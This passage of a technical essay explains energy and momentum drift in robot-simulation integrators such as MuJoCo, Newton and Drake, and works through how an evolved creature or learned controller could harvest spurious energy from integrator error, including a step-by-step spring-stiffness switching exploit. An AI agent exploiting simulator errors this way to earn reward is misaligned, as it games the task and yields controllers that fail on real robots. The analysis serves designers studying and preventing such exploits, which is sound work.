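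The shortened modified Hamiltonian is no longer exactly constant, but each step changes it by at most a multiple of h e^(−c/h), where c is a positive constant. After n steps these changes add up to at most a multiple of nh e^(−c/h). As long as the simulated time nh is below e^(c/2h), the total is below a multiple of e^(−c/2h), which is tiny when h is small. The true energy stays within order hᵖ of the modified one, so

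|H(now) − H(start)| ≤ C hᵖ for simulated times up to e^(c/2h).

The constants C and c depend on the system and the method, but not on h or the elapsed time. The theorem covers a length of time e^(c/2h), so halving the time step h squares that length. Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, credit Benettin and Giorgilli (1994) with the rigorous step from the formal series.

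The theorem has these conditions:

- The body moves only under forces that come from a Hamiltonian, which rules out friction, and this Hamiltonian doesn't depend on time.
- The Hamiltonian is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A force that switches on abruptly breaks this condition.
- The time step is fixed.
- The time step is small compared with the fastest vibration, so hω is well below 1. The constant c shrinks as ω grows, and Hairer calls the theory "useless" once hω is not small enough.
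- The positions and momenta stay within a bounded region.

Katona and colleagues object that the last condition assumes part of what a user would like to know. Sometimes the condition follows from the energy. If the states with roughly the starting energy form a bounded set, as they do for a spring, a simulation that nearly conserves energy can't leave that set. For two bodies attracted by gravity, the set isn't bounded, because they can come arbitrarily close and reach any speed without changing their total energy.

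Hairer and colleagues prove a weaker bound for Hamiltonians that are smooth but not analytic. The energy error of Störmer-Verlet is then at most Ch² + C_N hᴺt for times t up to h⁻ᴺ, where N is any positive whole number. The constant C_N depends on derivatives of the Hamiltonian up to order N + 1, so a sharp but smooth change in force can make it very large.

No symplectic method can conserve the true energy exactly in every Hamiltonian system, a result that *Numerical invariant tori of symplectic integrators for integrable Hamiltonian systems* (2018) attributes to Ge and Marsden. The band of energy error is therefore inherent to these methods, and exact energy balance requires a different kind of integrator.

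### How other methods drift

The energy error of a typical non-symplectic method of order p grows like thᵖ, where t is the simulated time and h is the step size (Offen and Ober-Blöbaum, 2021, *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*). A higher order or a smaller step slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Hairer compared two methods of order 8 on a planet's orbit over 100,000 revolutions, using step sizes that made the amount of computation similar. Energy and angular momentum drifted steadily under the non-symplectic method, while under the symplectic method energy showed no drift and angular momentum stayed constant up to rounding error.

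Gauckler and colleagues simulated the Sun and the outer planets, including Pluto, for 200,000 days. Explicit and symplectic Euler behaved as they do for a pendulum, although the symplectic runs used a much larger time step. Under implicit Euler, the planets spiralled inwards, fell into the Sun, and were then ejected.

That last result suggests that implicit Euler does not always remove energy. Katona and colleagues note that it steadily lowers the energy when the Hamiltonian is convex, or bowl-shaped, but gravitational energy is not convex, and neither is a pendulum's energy near the top of its circle. If implicit Euler simulates the pendulum above with h = 0.1, starting upright with p = 1, the first step raises the energy from 1.5 to about 1.505. The pendulum still loses energy over a full revolution, but an agent that could keep it near the top might gain energy and avoid the later loss.

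The guarantee covers exponentially long times, but a symplectic integrator can also make a difference in short simulations, such as the ten simulated seconds that a virtual creature may live. *Symplectic integrators in sub-Riemannian geometry* (Chyba, Hairer and Vilmart, 2006) shows that the difference can matter within a single cycle. One of its problems is equivalent to a particle moving between two valleys, starting close to the unstable balance point on the ridge between them. With a step size of h = 0.05, Störmer-Verlet and the exact solution both completed less than one cycle in the time simulated, while a second-order Runge-Kutta method completed more than one and a half. The Runge-Kutta particle spiralled outwards and returned too far from the balance point, so it didn't slow down there as it should have.

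### Why variational integrators also keep momentum

A variational integrator starts from the action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, summed over time. The true motion between two fixed positions makes the action stationary, meaning that a tiny change in the path doesn't change the action to first order. The integrator applies the same rule to a path made of discrete steps. Hairer and colleagues derive Störmer-Verlet this way, by joining the positions with straight lines and estimating the action of each step from its two ends.

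Let A(qₙ, qₙ₊₁) be the estimated action of one step, where qₙ lists the positions of all the parts. The rule that determines the next positions is

∂A(qₙ₋₁, qₙ)/∂qₙ + ∂A(qₙ, qₙ₊₁)/∂qₙ = 0.

The first term is the momentum with which the parts arrive at qₙ, and the second is minus the momentum with which they leave, so the rule sets the two momenta equal. If shifting the whole body leaves A unchanged, as it must in empty space for any sensible estimate, then the changes in A from moving the start and the end of the step cancel. The body therefore leaves qₙ with the same total momentum as it has when it arrives at qₙ₊₁. Together with the rule, this keeps the total linear momentum the same at every step, whatever the step size. If turning the whole body also leaves A unchanged, the same reasoning applies to angular momentum. *Time integrator based on rescaled Rodrigues parameters* (2021) gives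 both results for a system of rigid bodies.

McLachlan and Offen (2022) note in *Backward error analysis for conjugate symplectic methods* that variational and symplectic integrators are equivalent classes. Momentum conservation is guaranteed only if the estimated action also has the right symmetry. The argument also holds when the positions in q are joint angles, so a suitable variational integrator can conserve momentum in coordinates where MuJoCo's momentum drifted.

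Motors break the energy theorem but need not break the momentum theorem. Ober-Blöbaum, Junge and Marsden (2008), in *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control*, add control forces to the variational principle. A force changes the body's linear momentum only if it would do work if the whole body shifted, and its angular momentum only if it would do work if the whole body turned. A motor at a joint applies opposite torques to the two parts it connects, so it does no work in either case and changes neither momentum. Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues extend this result to the discrete motion, where momentum changes only by the amount the control forces contribute.

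A floating creature that starts at rest therefore can't propel itself through empty space with smooth internal forces, however it times them, provided the program solves each step's equations accurately. This matches the result of Dojo's astronaut test. The creature can still turn to face another way by changing its shape, as a falling cat does, which real physics allows at zero angular momentum. It might also gain spurious energy, but only in the movement of its parts around a stationary centre of mass. In water, those parts could push on something outside the body and turn that energy into speed, so the momentum guarantee would not have stopped Sims's swimmers.

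### How an agent can break the conditions

The energy theorem applies to a body left to move by itself. The table compares the theorem's conditions with what an evolved creature or learned controller can do.

| Condition | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian independent of time | Apply motor torques that vary with time |
| No friction or drag | Swim, or rub against the ground |
| Analytic Hamiltonian | Strike a surface |
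| Fixed time step | Move in ways that make an adaptive simulator change its step |
| hω well below 1 | Evolve smaller parts or stiffer joints, or speed up |
| Bounded motion | Gather speed without limit |

Breaking a condition removes the guarantee, but the agent doesn't necessarily gain energy. Time-varying torques change a body's energy even in exact physics, so there is no constant total for the theorem to apply to. Gauckler and colleagues warn that standard methods of adjusting the time step lose all the benefits of a symplectic integrator.

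Weak friction does less damage. Modin and Söderlind (2018), in *Geometric Integration of Hamiltonian Systems Perturbed by Rayleigh Damping*, study systems with a small drag force proportional to velocity, using methods that reduce to Störmer-Verlet when there is no drag. They prove that energy drains away at the correct rate as the drag becomes weak, and give conditions under which the modified Hamiltonian steadily decreases if the step is small enough. Two of their three methods solve the drag part exactly, so that part of the step can't reverse a body's motion. The drag on a small paddle that water stops within one time step is far too strong for these results to apply.

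An agent can push hω out of the safe range by moving more energetically. The spring in the earlier examples doesn't show this because its frequency is the same at every amplitude. Suppose a unit mass is subject to a restoring force of −x³, which stiffens as the mass moves away from the centre. With semi-implicit Euler, h = 0.1, and release from rest at x = 1, the energy stays within about 6 percent of its initial value. If the mass is released from rest at x = 15, the first step carries it to x = −18.75 at a speed of 337.5, and its energy rises almost sevenfold, from about 12,700 to about 87,900.

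Both runs use the same integrator, time step and force law, and neither involves a motor, friction or contact. A controller could do real work to reach the larger amplitude, then switch off its motors and let the integrator supply the rest of the energy. A designer therefore has to choose the time step for the most violent motion the agent can reach.

The energy band can also widen well before a simulation becomes unstable. Ohsawa (2025), in *Explicit Symplectic Integrators for Massive Point Vortex Dynamics*, studied vortices in a quantum fluid, where a small parameter ε measures the mass attached to each vortex. With a second-order symplectic method and time step h, the modified Hamiltonian differed from the true one by order h²/ε when the vortices started out moving gently, and by order h²/ε² when they started out oscillating rapidly. With ε = 0.01, the second estimate is a hundred times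 the first at the same time step. The energy doesn't drift in either case, but an agent that can choose its motion can influence the size of the temporary error.

A symplectic integrator provably prevents steady energy growth in an unpowered, frictionless body that touches nothing, over the very long times the theorem covers. The time step must also be small enough for the body's fastest motion. None of the recorded exploits involved such a body. Sims's swimmers had muscles and pushed against water, and his jumpers depended on collisions. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to show that a symplectic integrator would have stopped any of these exploits.

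## Why the semi-implicit step of robot simulators is often not symplectic

Many robot simulators use a semi-implicit step, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. This step is symplectic for a mass on a spring, so the energy error stays bounded. It usually isn't symplectic for a jointed robot, because the robot's inertia changes as its joints move. A simulated mechanism with no friction, motors or contacts can therefore gain energy steadily.

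### One step in joint coordinates

A simulator that works in joint coordinates describes a robot by its joint angles and sliding distances, plus the position and orientation of its base if the base can move. Let q list these positions and v their velocities. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, gives the equation of motion as

M(q)v̇ + c(q, v) = τ + Jᵀf.

Here v̇ is the acceleration, τ is the applied forces, such as those from motors and springs, and Jᵀf is the forces from contacts and other constraints. The mass matrix M(q) relates forces at the joints to accelerations. It depends on q because the same arm, for example, is harder to turn at the shoulder when outstretched than when folded.

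The term c(q, v) contains gravity and two effects of motion. The centrifugal terms push parts outwards when the robot turns. The Coriolis terms change the turning speed when a part moves in or out, as when a spinning skater pulls in her arms.

Without contacts, one semi-implicit step goes as follows:

1. Calculate M(qₙ) and c(qₙ, vₙ) from the old positions and velocities.
2. Solve M(qₙ)a = τ − c(qₙ, vₙ) for the acceleration a.
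3. Update the velocity: vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + ha.
4. Update the position: qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + hvₙ₊₁.

DART follows the same order, but for rotations it replaces the simple sum in the last line with a formula that always gives a valid orientation.

If M is constant and the forces depend only on position, the velocity and position updates are both shears, so the whole step is symplectic. If M varies with q, the centrifugal and Coriolis terms make the change in velocity depend on the velocity, so the velocity update is no longer a shear. The position update adds a second distortion, because momentum is M(q)v and moving the joints changes the momentum that a given velocity represents. The step is not symplectic because the two distortions cancel only to first order in h, not exactly.

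A pendulum with one hinge has constant inertia, so the semi-implicit step is symplectic for it. Adding a second joint usually makes the inertia vary.

### A mass that slides along a turning arm

The simplest useful example is a 1 kg mass that slides without friction along a very light arm, which turns freely about a pivot on a level table. The joint coordinates are polar coordinates, with r the mass's distance from the pivot and φ the arm's angle. Nothing pushes the mass, so it should travel in a straight line at constant speed.

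Let u be the sliding speed and Ω the turning speed. The kinetic energy is ½m(u² + r²Ω²), which depends on the position r. One semi-implicit step is

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + hrₙΩₙ²,
Ωₙ₊₁ = Ωₙ − 2huₙΩₙ/rₙ,
rₙ₊₁ = rₙ + huₙ₊₁,
φₙ₊₁ = φₙ + hΩₙ₊₁.

The angular momentum, L = mr²Ω, should stay constant. Substituting the updates gives

Lₙ₊₁/Lₙ = (1 + huₙ₊₁/rₙ)²(1 − 2huₙ/rₙ) ≈ 1 + h²(2Ωₙ² − 3uₙ²/rₙ²).

The first-order terms cancel, but the second-order terms don't. Suppose the mass starts 1 m from the pivot and isn't sliding, while the arm turns at 1 radian per second. After one step of 0.1 s, the mass is 1.01 m from the pivot and the arm still turns at the same speed. The angular momentum has risen by 2 percent and the energy from 0.5 to 0.515 joules. The volume of a small patch of nearby states, measured in positions and momenta, has also grown by about 6 percent, whereas a symplectic step would preserve it.

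The error comes entirely from the choice of coordinates. In ordinary x and y coordinates, semi-implicit Euler moves this mass exactly, because its inertia is constant and no force acts on it.

These gains might still cancel over time, as they do for a spring simulated with a symplectic method. To test this, attach the mass to the pivot with a spring of stiffness 1 N/m and zero natural length, and start it on an ellipse 2 m long and 1 m wide. The energy then falls when the mass is far from the pivot and rises when it is close. Expanding the energy change to second order in h and averaging over a full cycle gives a net rise, at a rate of about

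3hm × the average of (uΩ)².

This is positive unless the path is a circle or a straight line through the pivot. With a step of 0.01 s, the energy grows by about 0.7 percent per second at first, then faster as the ellipse narrows, and is up by roughly a quarter after 20 seconds. In x and y coordinates, the same integrator and time step keep the energy within about half a percent of its middle value indefinitely.

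The product uΩ is half the Coriolis acceleration, so the false energy is largest when a part moves quickly in or out while the body turns fast. A controller can use its motors to produce such a motion, and a cartwheeling runner in HalfCheetah, a standard reinforcement learning task, swings its legs while its whole body turns. The formula above applies only to the sliding mass. Whether a jointed body gains or loses energy depends on its shape and motion, and the semi-implicit step does not guarantee that the body won't gain energy steadily.

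### Spinning bodies

A single rigid body has a related problem even without joints. A spinning box usually wobbles unless it turns about one of its three principal axes, which for a uniform box run parallel to its edges. In a frame attached to the box, its inertia matrix I is constant, and its angular velocity w obeys

Iẇ = −g, where g = w × (Iw).

The vector g is the gyroscopic term. A cross product is perpendicular to both of its factors, so g is perpendicular to w and does no work in exact physics. An explicit update calculates it from the old angular velocity:

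wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − hI⁻¹g.

The rotational energy is ½w·Iw. Substituting the update gives a change of −hw·g + ½h²g·I⁻¹g, and the first term is zero. The second is positive whenever g is not zero, so every step adds energy to a wobbling body. The same fault makes a spring spiral outwards under explicit Euler. Updating the body's orientation with the new angular velocity doesn't prevent the energy gain, because the orientation doesn't appear in the equation for the body's spin.

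| Angular velocity used to calculate g | Change in energy per step |
|---|---|
| Old | +½h²g·I⁻¹g |
| Average of old and new | 0 |
| New | −½h²g·I⁻¹g |

Suppose the box has principal moments of inertia of 1, 2 and 3 kg m² and turns at 10 radians per second about each principal axis. With a step of 0.01 s, the first explicit update raises its energy by 0.56 percent, from 300 to about 301.7 joules. At a given time step, the fractional gain is proportional to the square of the spin speed, so the energy grows faster as the box speeds up.

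MuJoCo's developers changed their treatment of this problem three times in 2026. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the April release introduced the average-velocity rule for free bodies without joints, which conserved their kinetic energy to machine precision when no outside torque acted. In May, the developers switched the rule off in fluids and restricted it to one integrator. The rule held outside forces constant during each step, which made bodies gain energy in fluids and during contact.

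In July the developers replaced it with an approximate implicit update that also works with contacts and fluids. Free bodies no longer gain energy from spinning, but tumbling bodies lose some, at a rate proportional to (h|w|)² per step according to MuJoCo's manual. The developers gave up exact conservation in empty space for a method that stays stable when the body touches something, which is more useful for most simulated robots.

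In the recommended integrator, this correction applies only to free bodies with no parts jointed to them, such as a thrown box. It does not apply to the torso of a walking robot, which has legs jointed to it.

### How to make the step symplectic

One remedy is to store momentum instead of velocity. Symplectic Euler for a Hamiltonian H(q, p), where p lists the momenta, is

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ − h ∂H/∂q(qₙ, pₙ₊₁),
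qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h ∂H/∂p(qₙ, pₙ₊₁).

For the sliding mass, H is p_r²/(2m) + L²/(2mr²), plus the spring's energy if there is a spring. Since H doesn't depend on the angle φ, the method keeps L exactly constant. The rest of the step is

p_r,ₙ₊₁ = p_r,ₙ + h(L²/(mrₙ³) − krₙ),
rₙ₊₁ = rₙ + hp_r,ₙ₊₁/m,
φₙ₊₁ = φₙ + hL/(mrₙ²).

This needs no more computation than the faulty version. In the first example, without the spring, one step of 0.1 s changes the energy from 0.5 to 0.495 joules and leaves the angular momentum unchanged. The energy still has an error, but the error stays within a band, as is typical of a symplectic method, instead of drifting steadily.

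The arm is an unusually easy case because L is constant. In a general robot, each new momentum appears on both sides of its own equation, so the program has to solve a system of nonlinear equations at every step. MuJoCo's developers note that variational integrators must also be implicit when the inertia depends on the robot's configuration, and they list avoiding the extra computation as an advantage of their own continuous-time formulation.

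However, Mei, Wu and Jiang (2025) prove in *The Existence of Explicit Symplectic Integrators for General Nonseparable Hamiltonian Systems* that explicit symplectic methods exist even when the energy can't be split into a position term and a momentum term. Standard explicit Runge-Kutta methods are not symplectic. Mei and colleagues build on an approach they credit to Pihajoki, which simulates two copies of the system at once. Each part of the doubled energy takes its positions from one copy and its momenta from the other, so the program can advance each part without solving an equation.

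The two copies tend to drift apart. Tao added a coupling to hold them together. Jayawardana and Ohsawa forced them to agree after each step, which made the method symplectic for the original system but required an iterative solve. Mei and colleagues replaced that solve with explicit symplectic maps that bring the copies back together, and tested their methods on two mathematical systems, one with regular, fully solvable motion. Their proof removes an obstacle to explicit symplectic robot simulators, but neither test involved motors or contact, so the tests don't show how such a simulator would perform.

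Another remedy is to switch to maximal coordinates, which store the position and orientation of every body separately and use constraints to hold the joints together. Each body's mass is constant and its centre moves as if in x, y and z coordinates, so the configuration-dependent mass matrix disappears. The gyroscopic term remains and has to be handled separately. The constraints also have to preserve the symplectic structure, since an engine that repairs a separated joint by shifting the bodies back together can change their energy.

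### What current engines offer

MuJoCo has five integrators, and its manual doesn't describe any of them as symplectic. The developers added one of them, "discrete", in September 2026 and still describe it as under active development.

| MuJoCo integrator | Effects that it treats implicitly | Energy behaviour in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Damping in the joints | A complicated frictionless pendulum quickly diverges |
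| implicitfast | Most velocity-dependent forces, but not Coriolis and centrifugal terms in jointed bodies | The same pendulum quickly diverges |
| implicit | Velocity-dependent forces, including Coriolis and centrifugal terms | The pendulum loses energy |
| discrete | Damping, springs, position-controlled motors and constraints | Springs lose slightly more energy than under implicitfast |
| RK4 | None | The pendulum conserves energy well |

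The pendulum, which has several moving parts, is a documented case of the failure described above. The semi-implicit step makes its simulation diverge even though it has no motor or friction. The developers recommend implicitfast for most models and RK4 for systems that should conserve energy. They found that RK4 did better on such systems even when the single-step methods used a quarter of its time step, which made the amount of computation equal.

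MuJoCo also lets a user define damping as a polynomial in velocity, with a separate coefficient for each power. Some negative coefficients make the "damping" push a joint in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy, and MuJoCo doesn't check for them. No integrator can remove that energy, because it comes from the model. An evolutionary algorithm that could change the coefficients would need limits on them.

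Reinforcement learning often runs thousands of simulations in parallel on GPUs, and the GPU versions of MuJoCo support different integrators. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the JAX version supports Euler, RK4 and implicitfast, except that implicitfast doesn't work for models with fluid drag. When that documentation was written, the Warp version supported every MuJoCo integrator but lacked the energy-conserving rule for spinning bodies. A controller trained on a GPU may therefore encounter different energy errors from one trained in the standard version.

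Newton, an open-source GPU engine, offers several solvers, including one built on MuJoCo Warp. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's toolkit for training robots, can use MuJoCo Warp through Newton, according to Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)*. Newton's Featherstone solver uses joint coordinates, while its SemiImplicit, XPBD and Kamino solvers use maximal coordinates.

Newton's manual overstates the properties of two solvers. It describes the Featherstone solver as using "symplectic Euler", but updating joint velocities in this way is not symplectic when the mass matrix varies. For the SemiImplicit solver, it describes semi-implicit integration as a variational method that "preserves energy". Even where the method is symplectic, it only keeps the energy within a band, and an explicit gyroscopic term would remove that guarantee for rotation.

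According to the same page, the solver needs a time step small enough for the stiffness and damping in the model. By default, its joints have an attachment stiffness of 10,000 and a damping of 100. If these values are in standard units and the solver calculates both forces from the old state, the earlier formula for a spring with explicit drag gives a limit of about 1.8 milliseconds for a 0.1 kg part attached to a much heavier body. Longer steps are unstable, and a lighter part needs an even shorter step.

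NVIDIA advertises that PhysX, another engine used for robot training, supports momentum conservation and gyroscopic forces. In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov had found that PhysX ignored Coriolis forces. The gyroscopic term's effect on energy depends on whether the engine calculates it from the old velocity, the new one or an average.

Drake, a simulator for designing and analysing robots, has a fixed-step mode and a continuous mode. Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation* recommends the fixed-step mode for speed and robustness. Setting the time step to zero selects the continuous mode, in which the user can choose any of Drake's integrators. Drake's *Continuous Models for Simulation* describes an implicit Euler method and a third-order Runge-Kutta method that shortens its steps to meet an accuracy target. Both pages discuss accuracy and stability, but neither guarantees energy conservation.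 The accuracy target limits the estimated error of each step, but small errors in the same direction can still add up.

### Measured energy and momentum drift

In their 2015 comparison, Erez and colleagues tested energy conservation with two mechanisms. One was a planar chain of five bodies with five frictionless hinges. They set it moving and let it run without motors, so its kinetic energy and angular momentum should have stayed constant. The other was the floating humanoid, or "astronaut", which had 25 degrees of freedom in its original form. They doubled the time step repeatedly from 1/64 of a millisecond to 32 milliseconds and plotted the drift against simulation speed.

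On both mechanisms, MuJoCo with RK4 conserved energy better than the semi-implicit methods by orders of magnitude, but it lost this advantage in other tests that involved contact. Results for angular momentum were more mixed. The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) performed very well on the astronaut despite using an Euler method, which Erez and colleagues attributed to its semi-implicit treatment of Coriolis forces. Engines that used maximal coordinates conserved linear momentum more accurately with longer steps, perhaps because fewer steps accumulate less rounding error.

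SimBenchmark later compared five engines. Its creators, Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo, also developed RaiSim, one of the five. The table gives their ratings for two tests with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. More plus signs mean a better trade-off between speed and accuracy.

| Engine and integrator | Energy | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, RK4 | +++++ | ++++ |
| RaiSim | ++++ | +++ |
| Bullet | +++ | ++ |
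| MuJoCo, Euler | +++ | ++ |
| ODE | ++ | +++++ |
| DART | + | + |

SimBenchmark's *ANYmal momentum test*, which involved frictionless collisions, credits ODE's result to its maximal coordinates. But ODE was very slow at simulating the jointed robot, and it ranked near the bottom for energy.

To test energy conservation, Kang and Hwangbo dropped the ANYmal robot with its motors, damping, joint limits and contacts disabled. SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test* reports that RaiSim, which used a midpoint scheme, conserved energy best among the Euler-type engines. RaiSim ran about ten times as fast as MuJoCo with RK4.

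However, a falling robot is a poor test of whether a method is symplectic. If a body of mass m falls without turning or moving its joints, semi-implicit Euler loses exactly ½mg²h² of energy per step, where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. With a step of 0.01 s, that is about 0.48 joules per kilogram every second. The method is symplectic in this case, but the falling body gathers speed without limit, so the band around its energy keeps widening. Under constant gravity, this error is absent from both RK4 and a midpoint rule that moves the body with the average of its old and new velocities. The drop may therefore have favoured RK4 and RaiSim for a reason unrelated to the robot's changing inertia. Erez and colleagues avoided this problem by turning gravity off when they simulated the astronaut.

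The engines' integrator labels also explain little of the ranking. SimBenchmark lists both DART and MuJoCo's Euler option as semi-implicit Euler in joint coordinates, yet MuJoCo scored two grades higher for energy. The ratings also counted speed, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap came from energy drift.

### Damping can hide energy gain

A physics engine can keep simulated energy from growing either by conserving it or by removing some of it. Erez and colleagues warned that game engines sacrificed accuracy for stability by adding artificial damping or, in PhysX and Havok at the time, by ignoring Coriolis forces.

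Leaving out the gyroscopic term can cause an error that a test of energy alone would miss. A free box then keeps spinning about the same axis in space, and its kinetic energy stays exactly constant. But unless that axis is one of its principal axes, the box's angular momentum vector rotates about the axis even though no outside torque acts on the box.

Damping can hide a false energy gain at low speeds but not at high ones. Both Newton solvers that use symplectic Euler have a default angular damping of 0.05. Suppose this means that a spinning body loses 5 percent of its angular velocity per second, and so about 10 percent of its kinetic energy. For the box with principal moments of 1, 2 and 3, simulated with an explicit gyroscopic term and a step of 0.01 s, the false gain starts at about 0.6 percent per second when the box spins at 1 radian per second about each axis, so the damping hides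 it. At 10 radians per second about each axis, the gain starts at about 56 percent per second, far more than the damping removes. The gain and the damping balance at about 4.2 radians per second.

An engineer who tested the box only at low speed would see it lose energy and might conclude that the integrator was safe, but an agent rewarded for speed has a reason to find the faster motions that the test missed.

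Excess damping can also help an agent. A robot that has to land from a jump or stop a swinging arm must get rid of energy, and numerical damping removes some of it, so the motors have less to remove. The controller may then fail on a real robot, whose motors have to do all the braking. The energy lost to numerical damping appears in the energy balance as negative spurious energy.

*Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (2026) presents A-search, a method for elastic bodies that lets the user set the energy loss anywhere from zero to that of implicit Euler, without changing the time step. It moves between implicit Euler and A-1, a method that is symplectic for linear systems such as the mass on a spring. A researcher could use this kind of control to train an agent at one damping setting and replay its motion at another, to see whether its success depended on the integrator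 removing energy.

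## Controlled joints: extracting energy from a symplectic simulator

Even if a robot simulator's step is symplectic, the long-time energy theorem applies only while the Hamiltonian doesn't change with time. A motor can satisfy this condition if it behaves like a fixed spring, with a torque that depends only on the angle of its joint. The torque then comes from a potential energy, and the theorem can apply to the body and motor together. But most controllers also respond to velocity, time or what happened earlier, so there is no fixed energy function for the integrator to stay close to.

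*Numerical integration in celestial mechanics* (Bravetti, Seri and colleagues, 2019) extends Hamiltonian methods to bodies with drag proportional to velocity, where the drag coefficient and the potential may vary with time. Its integrators preserve a different geometric structure, suited to systems that lose energy. However, the coefficient and potential must be known functions of time, whereas an agent chooses forces in response to the body's motion.

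### Shadow work

In *Using Nonequilibrium Fluctuation Theorems to Understand and Correct Errors*, Sivak, Chodera and Crooks (2013) use the molecular-simulation term "shadow work" for the energy that a time step adds to a driven system. They study Langevin dynamics, which adds friction and random impulses to Newton's laws to represent the surrounding heat bath. Between the random impulses, their program moves the molecules with velocity Verlet, a form of the Störmer-Verlet method.

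Sivak and colleagues define shadow work by imagining two changes of Hamiltonian in each step. The first replaces the true Hamiltonian with the modified one, which they call the shadow Hamiltonian, and this changes the system's energy before anything moves. The integrator then moves the molecules while conserving the shadow energy, and the second change restores the true Hamiltonian. The shadow work is the net work these two changes do on the system. It equals the change in true energy during the symplectic part of the step, so a program can measure it without a formula for the shadow Hamiltonian.

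Their program also changes the forces on purpose, following a schedule. The energy change over a whole step is

ΔE = Q + W_prot + W_shad.

| Part of the step | What changes | Name of the energy change |
|---|---|---|
| First and last | Friction and random impulses change the velocities | Heat, Q |
| Middle | The program updates the Hamiltonian on schedule | Protocol work, W_prot |
| The rest | Velocity Verlet updates velocities and positions | Shadow work, W_shad |

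For a robot, protocol work corresponds to actuator work, and heat includes the energy that drag removes. Shadow work is then the spurious energy, as long as the program handles drag and motor changes without adding errors.

Without the heat bath or the schedule, shadow work rises and falls within the usual energy band, so its gains and losses largely cancel. The bath's random impulses disrupt this cancellation. Sivak and colleagues found that the time steps then add energy at a steady rate while the bath removes it as heat. Simulated water can similarly absorb the energy a swimmer gains from simulation error.

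This pumping pushes simulated water away from equilibrium. The disturbance can be measured as the most work another mechanical system could extract as the water settles back. For 220 flexible water molecules and a time step of 1 femtosecond, the measured value was 11.4 kT, where kT is the unit of thermal energy. That is roughly 1 percent of the molecules' average kinetic energy, which is about 990 kT. The disturbance grew as about the fourth power of the time step, so halving the step reduces it about 16-fold. Rigid molecules, which lack the fastest vibrations, reached a similar level only at about 5 femtoseconds.

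Sivak and colleagues' closest test to a powered joint used a particle in a trap that moved at constant speed. They ran it 100 million times and applied the Jarzynski equality, which calculates a free energy difference from the work done in many runs. The correct answer was zero, because the trap changed only in position. Counting protocol work alone gave a systematic error that grew roughly as the square of the time step. Adding the shadow work removed the error.

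They can also prevent the disturbance by accepting or rejecting each step at random, with a probability that depends on its shadow work, and reversing the velocities whenever a step is rejected. This method gives the right statistics for water at equilibrium, but it would be useless for a robot, which would sometimes start moving backwards for no physical reason.

To tell the three kinds of energy apart, the program must change the Hamiltonian in a separate substep. *Time Step Rescaling Recovers Continuous-Time Dynamical Properties for Discrete-Time Langevin Integration* (2013), also by Sivak, Chodera and Crooks, notes that several popular integrators have no such substep. A robot simulator also needs this substep to distinguish motor work from shadow work.

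These experiments used a schedule fixed in advance. An agent can instead watch the simulated motion and act when the integrator's error is in its favour.

### A spring with two stiffnesses

This example is an illustrative calculation, not a published experiment. It reuses the 1 kg mass on a frictionless spring, but an agent can now switch the stiffness instantly between 1 and 4 N/m. The spring is a physical part of the body, and the agent controls only the spring's stiffness.

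A spring of stiffness k, stretched by x, stores ½kx². Raising the stiffness from 1 to 4 therefore requires the agent to supply 1.5x² joules, and lowering it back to 1 returns 1.5x² joules to the agent.

Suppose that, in exact physics, the agent stiffens the spring as the mass passes x = 1 m, moving inwards at 1 m/s. The mass swings through the centre to the far side and comes back through x = 1 m at the same speed, now moving outwards. The agent softens the spring there, and the mass swings out and returns to its starting state. Stiffening the spring takes 1.5 joules of work, and softening it returns the same amount. Any sequence of switches that brings the mass and the spring back to their starting state yields no net energy, because the agent's net work equals the change in stored energy, which is zero.

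The simulator now integrates the mass's motion with semi-implicit Euler, updating velocity first, with a time step of 0.01 s. The agent stiffens the spring at (x, v) = (1, −1) and softens it at (1.01, 1).

| Stage | Stored energy before (J) | Stored energy after (J) | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to stiffness 4 at (1, −1) | 1.00000 | 2.50000 | Agent pays 1.50000 |
| Swing to (1.01, 1) | 2.50000 | 2.54020 | Integrator adds 0.04020 |
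| Switch to stiffness 1 at (1.01, 1) | 2.54020 | 1.01005 | Agent receives 1.53015 |
| Swing back to (1, −1) | 1.01005 | 1.00000 | Integrator removes 0.01005 |

The mass and the spring are back in their starting state, and the agent has received about 0.030 joules, which is 1.2 percent of the 2.5 joules the system held after the first switch.

The invariant of semi-implicit Euler confirms that the mass can make both swings. For stiffness k it is

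Q = v² + kx² − hkxv.

Q is 5.04 at both (1, −1) and (1.01, 1) when k = 4, and 2.01 at both points when k = 1. For either value of k, the two points therefore lie on the same curve that the simulated mass follows.

Whole time steps reach these points only approximately. The stiff swing takes about 268.0 steps and the soft swing about 156.6, so the program can't land exactly on the starting state. The agent loses little by switching at the nearest step, because the gain doesn't require a perfect cycle. If the agent changes the stiffness by Δk at position x and velocity v, the change in Q/2 exceeds the agent's payment by exactly

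−½h Δk xv.

This is positive when the agent stiffens the spring as the mass approaches the centre or softens it as the mass moves away. Each of the two switches in the example creates about 0.015 joules, and the cycle lasts about 4.25 seconds, so the agent collects an average of about 7 milliwatts. If the agent stiffened the spring on the way out and softened it on the way in, it would lose about as much energy.

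An agent rewarded for speed could leave the energy in the mass. If it softens the spring at x = 1 instead of 1.01, the total work it does by changing the stiffness is exactly zero, and the mass returns to x = 1 at 1.03 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

The simulated energy stays within its normal band during each swing. The agent gains energy by switching stiffness near the top of one band and near the bottom of the other. A limit on the temporary error at each stiffness therefore does not limit the total energy the agent can collect by switching repeatedly.

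### Velocity Verlet and a third stiffness

Velocity Verlet removes this particular exploit. Assume that the program recalculates the spring force as soon as the stiffness changes. For stiffness k, the method then conserves

v² + k(1 − h²k/4)x².

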